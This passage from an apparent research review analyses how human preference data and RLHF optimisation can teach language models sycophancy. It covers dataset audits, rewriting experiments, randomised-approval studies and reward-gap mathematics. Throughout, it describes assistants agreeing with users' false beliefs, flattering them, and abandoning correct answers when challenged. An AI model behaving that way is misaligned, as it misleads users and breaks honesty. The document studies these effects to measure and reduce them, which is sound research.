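|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on valid claims | +13.9% | +13.4% | +3.2% |
| Margin on invalid claims | +6.7% | −3.5% | +4.1% |
| Implied bonus for agreement | 10.3 points | 5.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Implied bonus for accuracy | 3.6 points | 8.5 points | −0.5 points |

By this estimate, accuracy mattered more than agreement on Chatbot Arena, and agreement mattered more in HH-RLHF. Each invalid slice has a few hundred pairs, so any of the bonuses could be off by four or five points. The estimate also assumes that conversations about valid and invalid claims are otherwise alike and have similar shares of ties. The agreement bonus includes any quality that accompanies agreement whether or not the user is right, such as warmth or willingness to do the task.

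Stakes, meaning the harm that mishandling the claim could cause, had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the margin fell from +12.5% to +2.9% in HH-RLHF but rose from +7.8% to +16.3% on Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment it stayed close to zero. Careful raters would produce a decline like the one in HH-RLHF, since endorsing a bad medical decision does more damage than endorsing a bad film. The rise on Chatbot Arena is more worrying, although it may partly reflect refusals, which are more common on high-stakes questions and which voters there dislike.

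### Three ways of collecting preferences

The datasets differ in who chose the answers, what they were asked to do and which answers they saw. Any of these differences could explain why Community Alignment's margin is so much smaller.

HH-RLHF reflects the preferences of very few people. When Bai and colleagues were selecting which crowdworkers to keep, they found that roughly 20 had produced about 80% of their data. A large number of pairs therefore measures this group's preferences precisely but is weaker evidence about other people's.

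The positive margins in HH-RLHF appeared even though the instructions to workers discouraged sycophancy, at least about facts. The detailed version directed workers to check plausible factual claims and included the warning "Be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false!" It also allowed for sympathy when a user described a difficult personal situation.

The HH-RLHF crowdworkers wrote the requests themselves, although for pay and sometimes from suggested topics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead describe them as simulated users who chose as if they had written the requests. Because the workers did write them, HH-RLHF is more like Chatbot Arena, where people ask their own questions and vote on the answers. This similarity may help explain why agreement won about 59% of untied pairs in both.

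To build Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, trained them, tested their attention and checked their written explanations. Some conversations began with a prompt the researchers supplied, so the annotator was judging replies to somebody else's words. The annotators wrote all later messages themselves.

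Zhang and colleagues also made the answers differ on purpose. At the first turn, one model wrote three of the four answers together, with instructions to represent diverse values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama, Meta's language model. They did this because models answering independently tend to express the same values, and people can't show a preference between options they never see. However, answers with different values may still treat the user's claim in the same way. One answer to a grieving user might mention faith and another might not, but both would accept that the user is grieving. This could explain many of the ties, which made up 69.8% of pairs.

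The subjects people discussed don't fully explain the gap. Community Alignment conversations involved self-perception more often (37%, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena) and factual claims less often. But even on valid factual claims alone, its margin is only +4.1%, compared with more than +14% in the other two datasets. Language doesn't explain the gap either, because the margin in the English part of Community Alignment is even smaller, at +0.7%.

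The researchers suggest that annotators in a study of values may have judged answers more critically than people choosing what they personally liked. This is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that the answers differed less in quality because one model wrote most of them. Telling these explanations apart would require giving raters the same pairs of answers under each set of instructions.

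### What correct agreement can teach

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that their results weaken the simple account that raters like agreement and so teach models to flatter. They are right that the data don't show a general preference for flattery. Community Alignment shows almost no overall preference for agreement, and elsewhere the preference varies with the claim, the user and the stakes. But they also conclude that the preference is often largest where agreement is appropriate, which fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the margins were higher on invalid and contested moral claims than on valid factual ones.

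They also point out that rewarding correct agreement could by itself teach a preference model sycophancy. In the invented set of 1,000 pairs used earlier to show the effect of labelling mistakes, the raters cared only about truth, but the agreeing answer still won 560 pairs because most users were right. A preference model that can tell true claims from false ones would learn to favour agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong. One that can't would learn only that agreement wins 56% of the time, so it would favour agreement even when the user's claim is false.

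This is least likely with simple facts that the preference model has learned well, and more likely with obscure facts or personal plans. To reduce the risk, the researchers recommend checking the mix of valid and invalid claims before training and giving more weight to pairs where the user needed correcting. Pairs in which both answers agree inappropriately with the user need new answers, because reweighting can't fix them.

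The labels may also miss some of the ways preference data affect a model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often assistants abandoned a correct answer to a multiple-choice question after the user objected. It found that this behaviour could spread even through neutral data, depending on which model generated the data. An audit that checks each pair for agreement could miss this effect.

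Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a preference model or an assistant on the pairs they graded; their separate training experiment used rubrics written by an AI model. The audit therefore measures an association between agreement and human choice. It does not show whether a model trained on these choices would learn to agree with users only when they are right or in general.

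## Tests that change only the flattery: rewritten answers and randomised users

An experiment can avoid the confounders in existing answer pairs by changing only the agreement or flattery in an answer. In the bakery example, an experimenter could add "I can see why you're excited about this" to Answer B, which advises the user to keep the job for now. If raters then choose B more often, the added sentence caused the increase.

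Even a large sample can't isolate the effect of flattery if the answers also differ in other ways. *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, covers more than 100,000 human comparisons and concludes that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1. But participants talked to two different models before comparing them, and a model that flatters more may also differ in knowledge or style.

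In some experiments, researchers rewrite an answer to add or remove flattery and record which version people or preference models choose. In others, they randomly assign people to an AI system that either approves or disapproves of their conduct, then ask them to rate the system.

### Why both versions need rewriting

The simplest rewriting test uses a language model to change one quality of an answer, then compares the preference model's scores for the original and the rewrite. But language models also make unrequested changes, such as correcting typos. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose rewriting the answer a second time to reverse the requested change, then comparing the scores of the two rewrites. Since the language model produced both rewrites, its typo corrections should appear in both.

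They tested this with a quality that shouldn't matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, then had GPT-4o change the opening and change it back. One review went through these stages:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Preference model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

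Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other estimates became steadily worse.

The quantity they want is the *average treatment effect*, meaning the average change in score when only the chosen quality changes:

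$$\text{ATE} = E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

Here $R$ is the preference model's score, $X$ is the user's message, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same answer with and without the quality. For an answer $y$ that starts without the quality, the estimate is

$$\delta = R(x, \text{Re}(y, 1)) - R(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 1), 0))$$

where $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ means "rewrite $y$ to have the quality" and $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ means "rewrite $y$ to lack it". For an answer that starts with the quality, the rewrites happen in the opposite order. Averaging $\delta$ over many answers gives the effect.

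Reber and colleagues prove that this average is correct under two main assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when adding the quality as when removing it. The second is that the score is a sum $f(w) + g(\xi)$, where $w$ is the chosen quality and $\xi$ stands for the unwanted changes. The two rewrites' scores then differ by $f(1) - f(0)$ plus a difference in $g$ that averages to zero.

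Flattery could easily violate the first assumption, because adding a compliment usually makes an answer longer and removing it makes the answer shorter. Suppose a preference model adds 0.1 to an answer's score for flattery itself, 0.2 for the extra sentence and 0.5 for GPT-4o's general tidying. An original answer that scores 1.0 rises to 1.8 when the first rewrite adds a compliment, then falls to 1.5 when the second removes it. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.8 for flattery. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out the tidying but not the difference in length, so it gives 0.3, which is still three times the true effect.

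The second assumption fails if readers value flattery more in some answers than in others. They might, for instance, enjoy a compliment before good advice but resent one before a refusal.

Reber and colleagues measured the effects of length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment, but not agreement. For several leading preference models, the first three effects were much smaller than a plain comparison of answers suggested, and the effect of sentiment was larger. The researchers suggest that these models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of comparing long answers with short ones that differ in other ways. A plain comparison could also overstate or understate the effect of agreement.

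### Five rewritten features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (ICLR 2026), applied double rewriting to five features: length, structure (mostly lists), technical jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. GPT-4o first answered each query "in the most helpful way". To add sycophancy, it then made the answer more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without overdoing it. It then followed a second instruction to remove any text meant to be agreeable.

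Under these instructions, sycophancy means a validating tone. The advice could stay the same, as in the version of Answer B with the added sentence about excitement. The user did not have to hold a mistaken belief, and a query about the history of a research field gives an assistant little to agree with.

For every feature except vagueness, Prolific participants compared the two versions of 100 answers. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the queries often needed specialist knowledge. Three people judged each pair, could call it a tie, and had to explain their choice. The researchers discarded pairs without a majority for either version, which left 85 for sycophancy. Four preference models, all trained on the same public collection of about 80,000 comparisons, also chose between the versions.

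| Feature added | Preference models chose the altered answer | People chose the altered answer | Models and people chose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | About 47% or 61% | More often than the models | 40.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | About 42% |
| Structure | About 89% | About 89% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | About 50% |
| Vagueness | 61% | Less often than the models | About 51% |

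The figures marked "about" come from working backwards from the paper's averages and confidence intervals. Two values fit equally well for the models' rate on sycophancy.

The length row shows that existing pairs can be misleading. People favoured more verbose answers in the datasets that *Feedback Forensics* covers, but when only the length changed, people chose the longer version about a third of the time. The longer answers in those datasets probably won because they contained more of what people wanted.

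### Flattery is the exception

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that preference models overvalue superficial qualities. Across the five features, the models chose the altered answer more than 60% of the time on average and differed from the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For sycophancy, however, the models chose the altered answer less often than people did.

If people chose the flattering version more often overall, then in at least half of the 40.6% of pairs where the model and the human majority disagreed, people must have chosen flattery and the model the plain version. Models therefore favoured flattery against the human majority in at most about 20% of pairs.

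Much of the disagreement probably comes from noise in the human judgements. The researchers report 74.1% agreement for sycophancy, counting a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two-thirds, so the three judges were unanimous on about 22% of the 85 pairs with a majority. Judges who chose at random and called a tie 10% of the time would have reached a majority on about 85 of the 100 pairs and been unanimous on about 21% of those. The judges were therefore about as consistent as random choice, and no preference model could reliably match their majority choices.

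Flattery may still have had an effect. If 56% of the votes that weren't ties had gone to the flattering version, as the effect of agreement in the 2023 regression would predict, the unanimous share would still have been about 22%. At 75%, it would have been about 36%, which would be hard to reconcile with the result. The data therefore fit a small preference for flattery, or none, better than a large one.

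Eighty-five pairs are also too few to distinguish a 6-point effect from zero, because the 95% interval around the share won by the flattering version extends about 11 points on either side. Detecting a 6-point effect reliably would take roughly 550 pairs.

Length may also have distorted the comparison. GPT-4o had instructions to change nothing else when it rewrote answers for length, but not when it rewrote them for sycophancy. If the flattering versions were longer, people, who mostly preferred shorter answers, would have chosen them less often, and the models, which mostly preferred longer ones, would have chosen them more often. The real difference between people's and models' preference for flattery could then be larger than the measured one.

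### Teaching preference models to reject flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the models by adding *counterfactual pairs* to their training data. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one. They made 500 of these pairs for sycophancy. No person judged them, so the preference against flattery came from the researchers rather than from raters.

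In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the original training data, answers with more structure or jargon tended to win, which gave good reason to suspect the data as a source of bias towards those features. The correlation between sycophancy and winning was about the same in the training data as in people's choices between the rewritten answers, so the data don't seem to have given flattery an unusual advantage.

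The table gives the changes after further training, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the altered answer | Change in how often models and people chose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
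| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

On average, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, almost entirely because it fell for jargon and vagueness. For sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, well within the margin of error. The models' scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether preference models pick the better answer, barely changed for any feature.

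Bharadwaj and colleagues call the sycophancy result an overcorrection, since the models already chose flattery less often than people did. A developer who wants a preference model to predict raters' choices should avoid this training, but one who thinks raters are too fond of flattery might want this result. The human majority is a sensible standard for jargon and vagueness, where people's judgement seems sound, but a poor one for sycophancy, where people's own choices may be the problem.

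### Randomly assigned approval

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran much larger experiments, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 2,405 people in the United States advice on personal conflicts, randomly assigning each person to advice that approved or disapproved of their conduct. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in personality, mood and attitude to AI, so a difference in their ratings must come from the advice.

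In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person who posted to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. Each participant read and rated one reply. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. In the second, participants saw only the neutral replies, and some were told that a person had written them.

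In the third experiment, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat each participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The next table shows how much higher the approving advice scored, with 95% intervals. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

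| Rating | Imagined disputes, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined disputes, varying stated source (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
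| Willingness to return | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The first two columns probably overstate the average difference. Cheng and colleagues also describe the 0.64 as a rise of about 9%, which would require the disapproving replies to average 7.1, but the scale's maximum is 7. Their regression probably included an interaction between approval and tone, in which case 0.64 applies to only one of the two tones. The live chat's figures are easier to interpret because it had no second condition. Its rise of 0.46 is also about 9%, from an average of about 5.1.

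The live-chat result can be put on roughly the same scale as the earlier studies. The interval implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the groups' average ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant who received approval would rate the advice higher than one who received disapproval would about 59% of the time. In the 2026 audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the untied pairs in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

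The match is partly a coincidence. The experiment compared full approval with full disapproval, while the answers in most preference pairs differ much less in agreement. But some of the variation in the experiment's ratings came from people using the scale differently. That variation would disappear if the same person compared both answers, which could produce a preference well above 59%.

### Approval, or relief from disapproval

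These experiments are the strongest evidence that flattery affects ratings, the first step in the causal chain from preferences to sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues could show only that agreement and choice were correlated. In the live chat, a randomly assigned instruction to approve or disapprove changed how good people thought the advice was.

The experiments don't show whether people like approval or dislike disapproval, because they had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read neutral replies as approval. If neutral replies would have scored as high as approving ones, the whole effect would come from participants marking down disapproving replies.

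The live chat also didn't establish who was in the wrong. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and the disapproving model condemned the user's conduct whatever had happened. Some participants had probably behaved reasonably and were right to rate that model poorly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would call criticism of those participants inappropriate pushback, which Chatbot Arena voters strongly disliked. The imagined disputes are better because forum users had judged the writers to be in the wrong, but the participants had nothing personal at stake.

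The replies also differed in more than approval. In a preprint with the same title, which covers two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain how they made the replies to the imagined disputes. The approving replies were GPT-4o's own. For the disapproving ones, GPT-4o rewrote its reply to follow the arguments of a Reddit user who had blamed the writer. Only one reply in each pair was rewritten, and the two gave different reasons for their verdicts. With four disputes, a few weak arguments on one side could affect the result. The live chat avoids the rewriting problem because the model wrote both kinds of reply afresh, but their arguments still differed.

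Friendliness is a less likely explanation, because making the replies warmer had no significant effect on their rated quality, whereas changing their verdict did. This also limits what the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues can show about approval. Its instructions mostly changed the tone, and people may care much more about being told they were right than about being complimented.

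Participants rated a reply's quality 0.64 higher when they believed a person had written it than when they believed the same words came from an AI. Approval added 0.90 in the same experiment. The effect of approval was therefore substantial, but of the same order as the effect of changing only the stated source.

### When flattery and truth conflict

Participants may have rated approving advice highly because they believed it. They often called the approving AI "objective" or "fair", and mentioned objectivity about equally often in both groups. People who think they behaved well will see a reply that agrees with them as more accurate, so their high ratings may be an honest attempt to reward accuracy. Training on these ratings would still reward approval, but asking raters to value accuracy more wouldn't help.

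None of these experiments with people compared agreement with a verified truth. A forum's verdict on a family quarrel is a moral judgement, and most of the rewritten answers made no claim about whether the user was right. Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers, but they tested preference models instead of people. Shapira and colleagues also used preference-model scores to compare answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user.

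Measuring how flattery and correctness each affect human raters would take four versions of each answer: correct and flattering, correct and plain, wrong and flattering, and wrong and plain. Having the same raters compare these versions would measure both effects on the same scale. Comparing the wrong, flattering answer with the correct, plain one would show how often raters choose flattery over correctness. Testing agreement as well as tone would require prompts in which the user states a belief, correct in half of them and mistaken in the other half.

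## Reward gaps and optimisation: what a small preference for agreement does in training

Raters' measured preference for agreement is usually small. It was 6 percentage points in the 2023 regression, and in the 2026 audit inappropriate agreement had an advantage of 0 to 8 points, depending on the dataset. But training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when this happens and in which direction behaviour shifts.

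### How training multiplies a small gap

Reinforcement learning balances an answer's score against the penalty, λ, for drifting away from the starting model. For a single prompt, the best possible compromise between the two has a known formula:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $x$ is the user's message, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the answer's probability before training, and $r$ is its reward, the score the preference model gives it. The optimisation pressure, $\beta$, equals $1/\lambda$, so a weaker penalty means more pressure. Training multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(\beta r)$, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

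In one prompt Shapira and colleagues used, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says they think the answer is yes, which is wrong. Suppose 30% of an assistant's answers agree with this user before training, and every agreeing answer scores 0.24 higher than every correction. A preference model would learn this gap from raters who chose the agreeing answer 56% of the time.

At a pressure of 5, training multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by $e^{5 \times 0.24} = 3.32$ relative to a correction. The agreeing answers then have a total weight of 0.3 × 3.32 = 0.996, against 0.7 for the corrections, so 59% of the assistant's answers agree.

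| Pressure | Agreeing answers score 0.24 higher | Agreeing answers score 0.24 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 35% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 11% |
| 10 | 83% | 4% |

The last column could describe raters who like agreement just as much. If agreement adds 0.24 to an answer's score and accuracy adds 0.48, the correction scores 0.24 higher, and training nearly eliminates agreement with the false belief. The sign of the net gap therefore matters more than the size of either effect. Even if we know that agreement is worth 6 points, we can't tell whether training will make an assistant more sycophantic without knowing how much the accuracy and other qualities of the correction are worth.

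The smaller the net gap, the more pressure it takes to change behaviour. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the same formula to another suspected bias, the effect of stressful working conditions on raters' choices. They calculate that a shift from 50% to 53% in those choices changes the reward difference by about 0.12. In the muscle example, raising agreement to 59% with a gap of 0.12 would take a pressure of 10, twice the pressure needed with a gap of 0.24.

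These percentages also hold if scores vary within each group, as long as they vary in the same way among agreeing answers and corrections.

The formula can't be used to predict how a real assistant will behave. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001, which corresponds to a pressure of 1,000. Under the formula, a gap of 0.24 would then make practically every answer agree with the user. Real training stops long before that point and also changes many other qualities of the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has yet measured the size of their effect in real systems.

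### The condition for a rise in agreement

Shapira and colleagues express the change in agreement on a prompt as

$$P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}} = \frac{p_1\, p_0\, (m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Before training, a share $p_1$ of answers agree and a share $p_0$ don't. The exponential averages $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ within those two groups. Since $p_1$, $p_0$ and $Z$ are positive, agreement rises exactly when $m_1 > m_0$.

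When the pressure is weak, ordinary averages are enough. The change is then approximately

$$\beta\, p_1\, p_0 \times (\text{average reward of agreeing answers} - \text{average reward of corrections})$$

The difference in brackets is the reward gap, so its sign determines whether agreement rises or falls. For the muscle prompt at a pressure of 1, the approximation gives a rise of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.24, or 5.0 percentage points, and the exact rise is 5.3 points.

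The product $p_1 p_0$ means that training has little effect on a model that is sure of its answer. The product is 0.21 when 30% of answers agree with the user, but only about 0.01 when 1% do. With a gap of 0.24, a model that starts at 1% agreement reaches 1.3% at a pressure of 1 and 3% at a pressure of 5. Shapira and colleagues say that a model's confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but this is true only at moderate pressure, since the same model would agree 10% of the time at a pressure of 10.

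The model's confidence in the correct answer also has to hold after the user gives an opinion. An assistant may correctly say that muscle can't turn into fat when asked neutrally, but still agree in 30% of its answers when the user suggests that it can. Training then starts from a 30% rate of agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. The change subtracts a penalty from the scores of agreeing answers, and for the muscle prompt this penalty equals the reward gap, 0.24. Engineers would need a reliable way to detect both the agreement and the false belief, because penalising agreement with correct users would make the assistant worse. The researchers did not test this correction.

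### When raters mostly choose agreement but the gap is negative

The next step connects the reward gap to what raters choose. Shapira and colleagues consider all pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction to the same prompt. If the preference model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the reward gap equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

$$\text{reward gap} = \text{average of } \ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correction wins})}$$

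Log-odds grow very large in magnitude as a probability approaches 0% or 100%, so a few one-sided pairs can outweigh many close ones. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in 90% of these pairs and a 1% chance in the other 10%. Raters then choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time. The log-odds are +0.41 in the close pairs and −4.60 in the others, which gives a gap of 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09. Agreeing answers therefore score lower on average, even though raters choose them more often.

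So a win rate, such as the 59% in the 2026 audit, isn't enough to tell whether the reward gap is positive or negative. Even the sign of the gap determines the direction of training only when optimisation pressure is weak. Strong pressure has opposite effects depending on which of two possible causes produced the heavy losses in this example.

| Why agreement loses heavily in 10% of pairs | Reward gap | Agreement at the start | Agreement at a pressure of 1 |
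|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the agreeing answers are terrible | −0.09 | 30% | 37% |
| A tenth of the corrections are superb | −0.09 | 30% | 4% |

In the first case, training quickly removes the terrible answers, leaving agreeing answers that score higher than the corrections. In the second, training makes the superb corrections much more common. Conversely, if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally persuasive, strong optimisation could favour them even though the average correction scores higher.

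Real preference models don't fit every choice perfectly, which further weakens the connection between rater bias and the reward gap. If all the win rates are between 10% and 90%, a rater bias of 0.24 guarantees a positive reward gap only when the model's predictions for these pairs are off by less than about 2.2 percentage points on average. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case with four answers and inconsistent raters, where the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the best-fitting preference model scores agreement 0.07 lower. A bias as small as the one in the 2023 regression could easily disappear or change sign in a fitted model.

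### Raters who label answers to their own messages

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data reward agreement more when the same person writes the message and judges the answers, because that person shares any mistaken beliefs in the message. If they are right, using independent raters should make preference models and assistants less sycophantic.

Independent raters would help more with unusual mistakes than with popular myths. Suppose raters who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and raters who don't hold it choose that answer 40% of the time. The people who wrote the messages all hold the belief, so they choose agreement 70% of the time. If 10% of independent raters also hold it, the group chooses agreement 43% of the time, and the preference for agreement is gone. If 40% of them hold it, the figure is 52%, and a small preference remains.

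Nobody has tested the conjecture directly. The 2026 audit is consistent with it. Agreement won more often in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where raters judged answers to their own messages, than in Community Alignment, where researchers supplied some of the messages. But the datasets also differ in other ways. A proper test would have the writer of each message and a stranger judge the same pair of answers.

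Even if writers clearly chose agreement more often than strangers did, they might do so because they hold the belief or because they enjoy having their own opinion confirmed. Asking the strangers what they believe before they see the answers would help separate these explanations, because strangers who hold the same mistaken belief have no personal stake in the message.

### Positive gaps on 30–40% of prompts

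Shapira and colleagues then measured how often preference models reward agreement with a mistaken user, using questions from several factual and mathematical benchmarks. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits being unsure. In others, the assistant has already answered and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user's position and 64 under instructions to put factual accuracy first. Three public preference models trained on human choices scored all 128 answers. The largest had about 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models that companies may use.

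The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. This preference for agreement was slightly more common when the user challenged an earlier answer, and about equally common for all three preference models.

Training can increase sycophancy overall even when only a minority of prompts have a positive gap. The preference model in the earlier example of 100 invented pairs favoured agreement by 2.2 on 40% of prompts and correction by 0.4 on the rest. If an assistant starts at 30% agreement on every prompt, a pressure of 1 raises agreement to 79% on the first group and lowers it to 22% on the second, for an overall rate of 45%. Shapira and colleagues report how many prompts had a positive gap but not the average gap, which is needed to predict whether weak pressure would raise or lower agreement.

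Whether optimisation raises or lowers an assistant's rate of agreement also depends on its starting rate. If scores vary in the same way among agreeing answers and corrections, very strong optimisation makes the assistant agree on almost all prompts where the reward gap favours agreement and almost none where it favours correction. If the gap favours agreement on 35% of prompts, the overall rate would approach 35%, which would be an increase for an assistant that starts at 20% but a decrease for one that starts at 50%.

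There are also several reasons to doubt that the 30–40% figure measures only a preference for agreement:

- **Style.** The instructions for agreeing answers prohibited any admission that the user might be wrong, which probably made the answers more assertive. The researchers acknowledge that the preference models may have rewarded this style, and that they did not control for length or the strength of positive sentiment.
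- **Ignorance.** As in the test of 266 misconceptions, a preference model may score a false answer higher because it doesn't know the true one, whatever the user believes.
- **Prompts where the user isn't wrong.** The paper's list of templates includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer. One of its example prompts asks for the assistant's favourite colour, and the user guesses blue. If the 30–40% includes prompts like these, some of the positive gaps are harmless.

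The answers were also written to instructions, while the theory concerns answers an assistant would write without them. An assistant might rarely agree so confidently or correct a user so directly, and the reward gap between its ordinary answers could be larger, smaller or reversed.

### Best-of-N on the two groups of prompts

Shapira and colleagues partly address this concern in their next experiment. They divided the prompts into those with a positive gap and those with a negative one. A different language model then answered each prompt N times without special instructions, and the preference model picked the highest-scoring answer. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one.

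This result is partly guaranteed by the design, because the same preference model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the gap, measured on one model's instructed answers, correctly predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selecting answers by preference-model scores can change sycophancy. It doesn't show that the scores favour agreement because human raters did.

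Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect. Suppose 30% of answers agree with the user, and every one of them scores slightly higher than every answer that corrects the user. The best of four answers will agree 76% of the time, and the best of eight will agree 94% of the time. The effect is much smaller if scores also depend on other qualities, such as clarity, detail and style. For example, if agreeing answers score 0.24 higher on average and scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 32 answers will agree only about 41% of the time.

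Shapira and colleagues also compared a public assistant before and after reinforcement learning, and found it more sycophantic afterwards on the full set of prompts. This fits their theory, but they do not report the gaps under the reward that trained this assistant, so they cannot show that a preference for agreement caused the increase.

### Mixed results with the Claude 2 preference model

Sharma and colleagues had already tried both kinds of optimisation on one of Anthropic's own preference models in 2023. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

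- **Feedback sycophancy:** the assistant comments more favourably on an argument if the user says they like it than if they say they dislike it.
- **Answer sycophancy:** the assistant's accuracy changes when the user suggests what the answer might be.
- **Mimicry sycophancy:** the user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the assistant repeats the mistake without correcting it.

For best-of-N sampling, a helpful-only version of Claude 1.3 generated 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model used to train Claude 2 picked the best from up to 32 of them. The researchers also measured sycophancy at several points during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 and of an older 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with a different preference model.

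| Measure | Best-of-N with the Claude 2 preference model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, older assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback sycophancy | No reduction reported | Rose | Rose |
| Answer sycophancy | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Mimicry sycophancy | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

The reductions under best-of-N suggest that the preference model's scores favoured accurate answers overall on those two tests. But when the researchers added a request for accuracy, as they did in the misconception test, the same model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. Its ordinary scores therefore gave agreement more weight than accuracy alone would justify. This matches the last column of the muscle example, where agreement raises an answer's score but accuracy raises it more.

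The mimicry result is harder to explain. Best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 preference model reduced mimicry, while training Claude 2 with the same preference model increased it. The starting models were different, which could account for some of the contrast, but the prompts may matter more. Best-of-N selects among answers to the poem prompts themselves, while reinforcement learning trains on a broad mixture of other prompts and affects answers about poems only indirectly. Most users in that mixture may be right about the facts they mention. An assistant rewarded for accepting what they say could learn to do so in general, and then accept a wrong attribution too.

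The formula from Shapira and colleagues treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out how training a real assistant on one prompt changes its answers to others. Because of this effect, the reward gap on prompts with false beliefs may not determine how sycophancy changes. Sharma and colleagues likewise say the outcome depends on the prompts and the method of optimisation.

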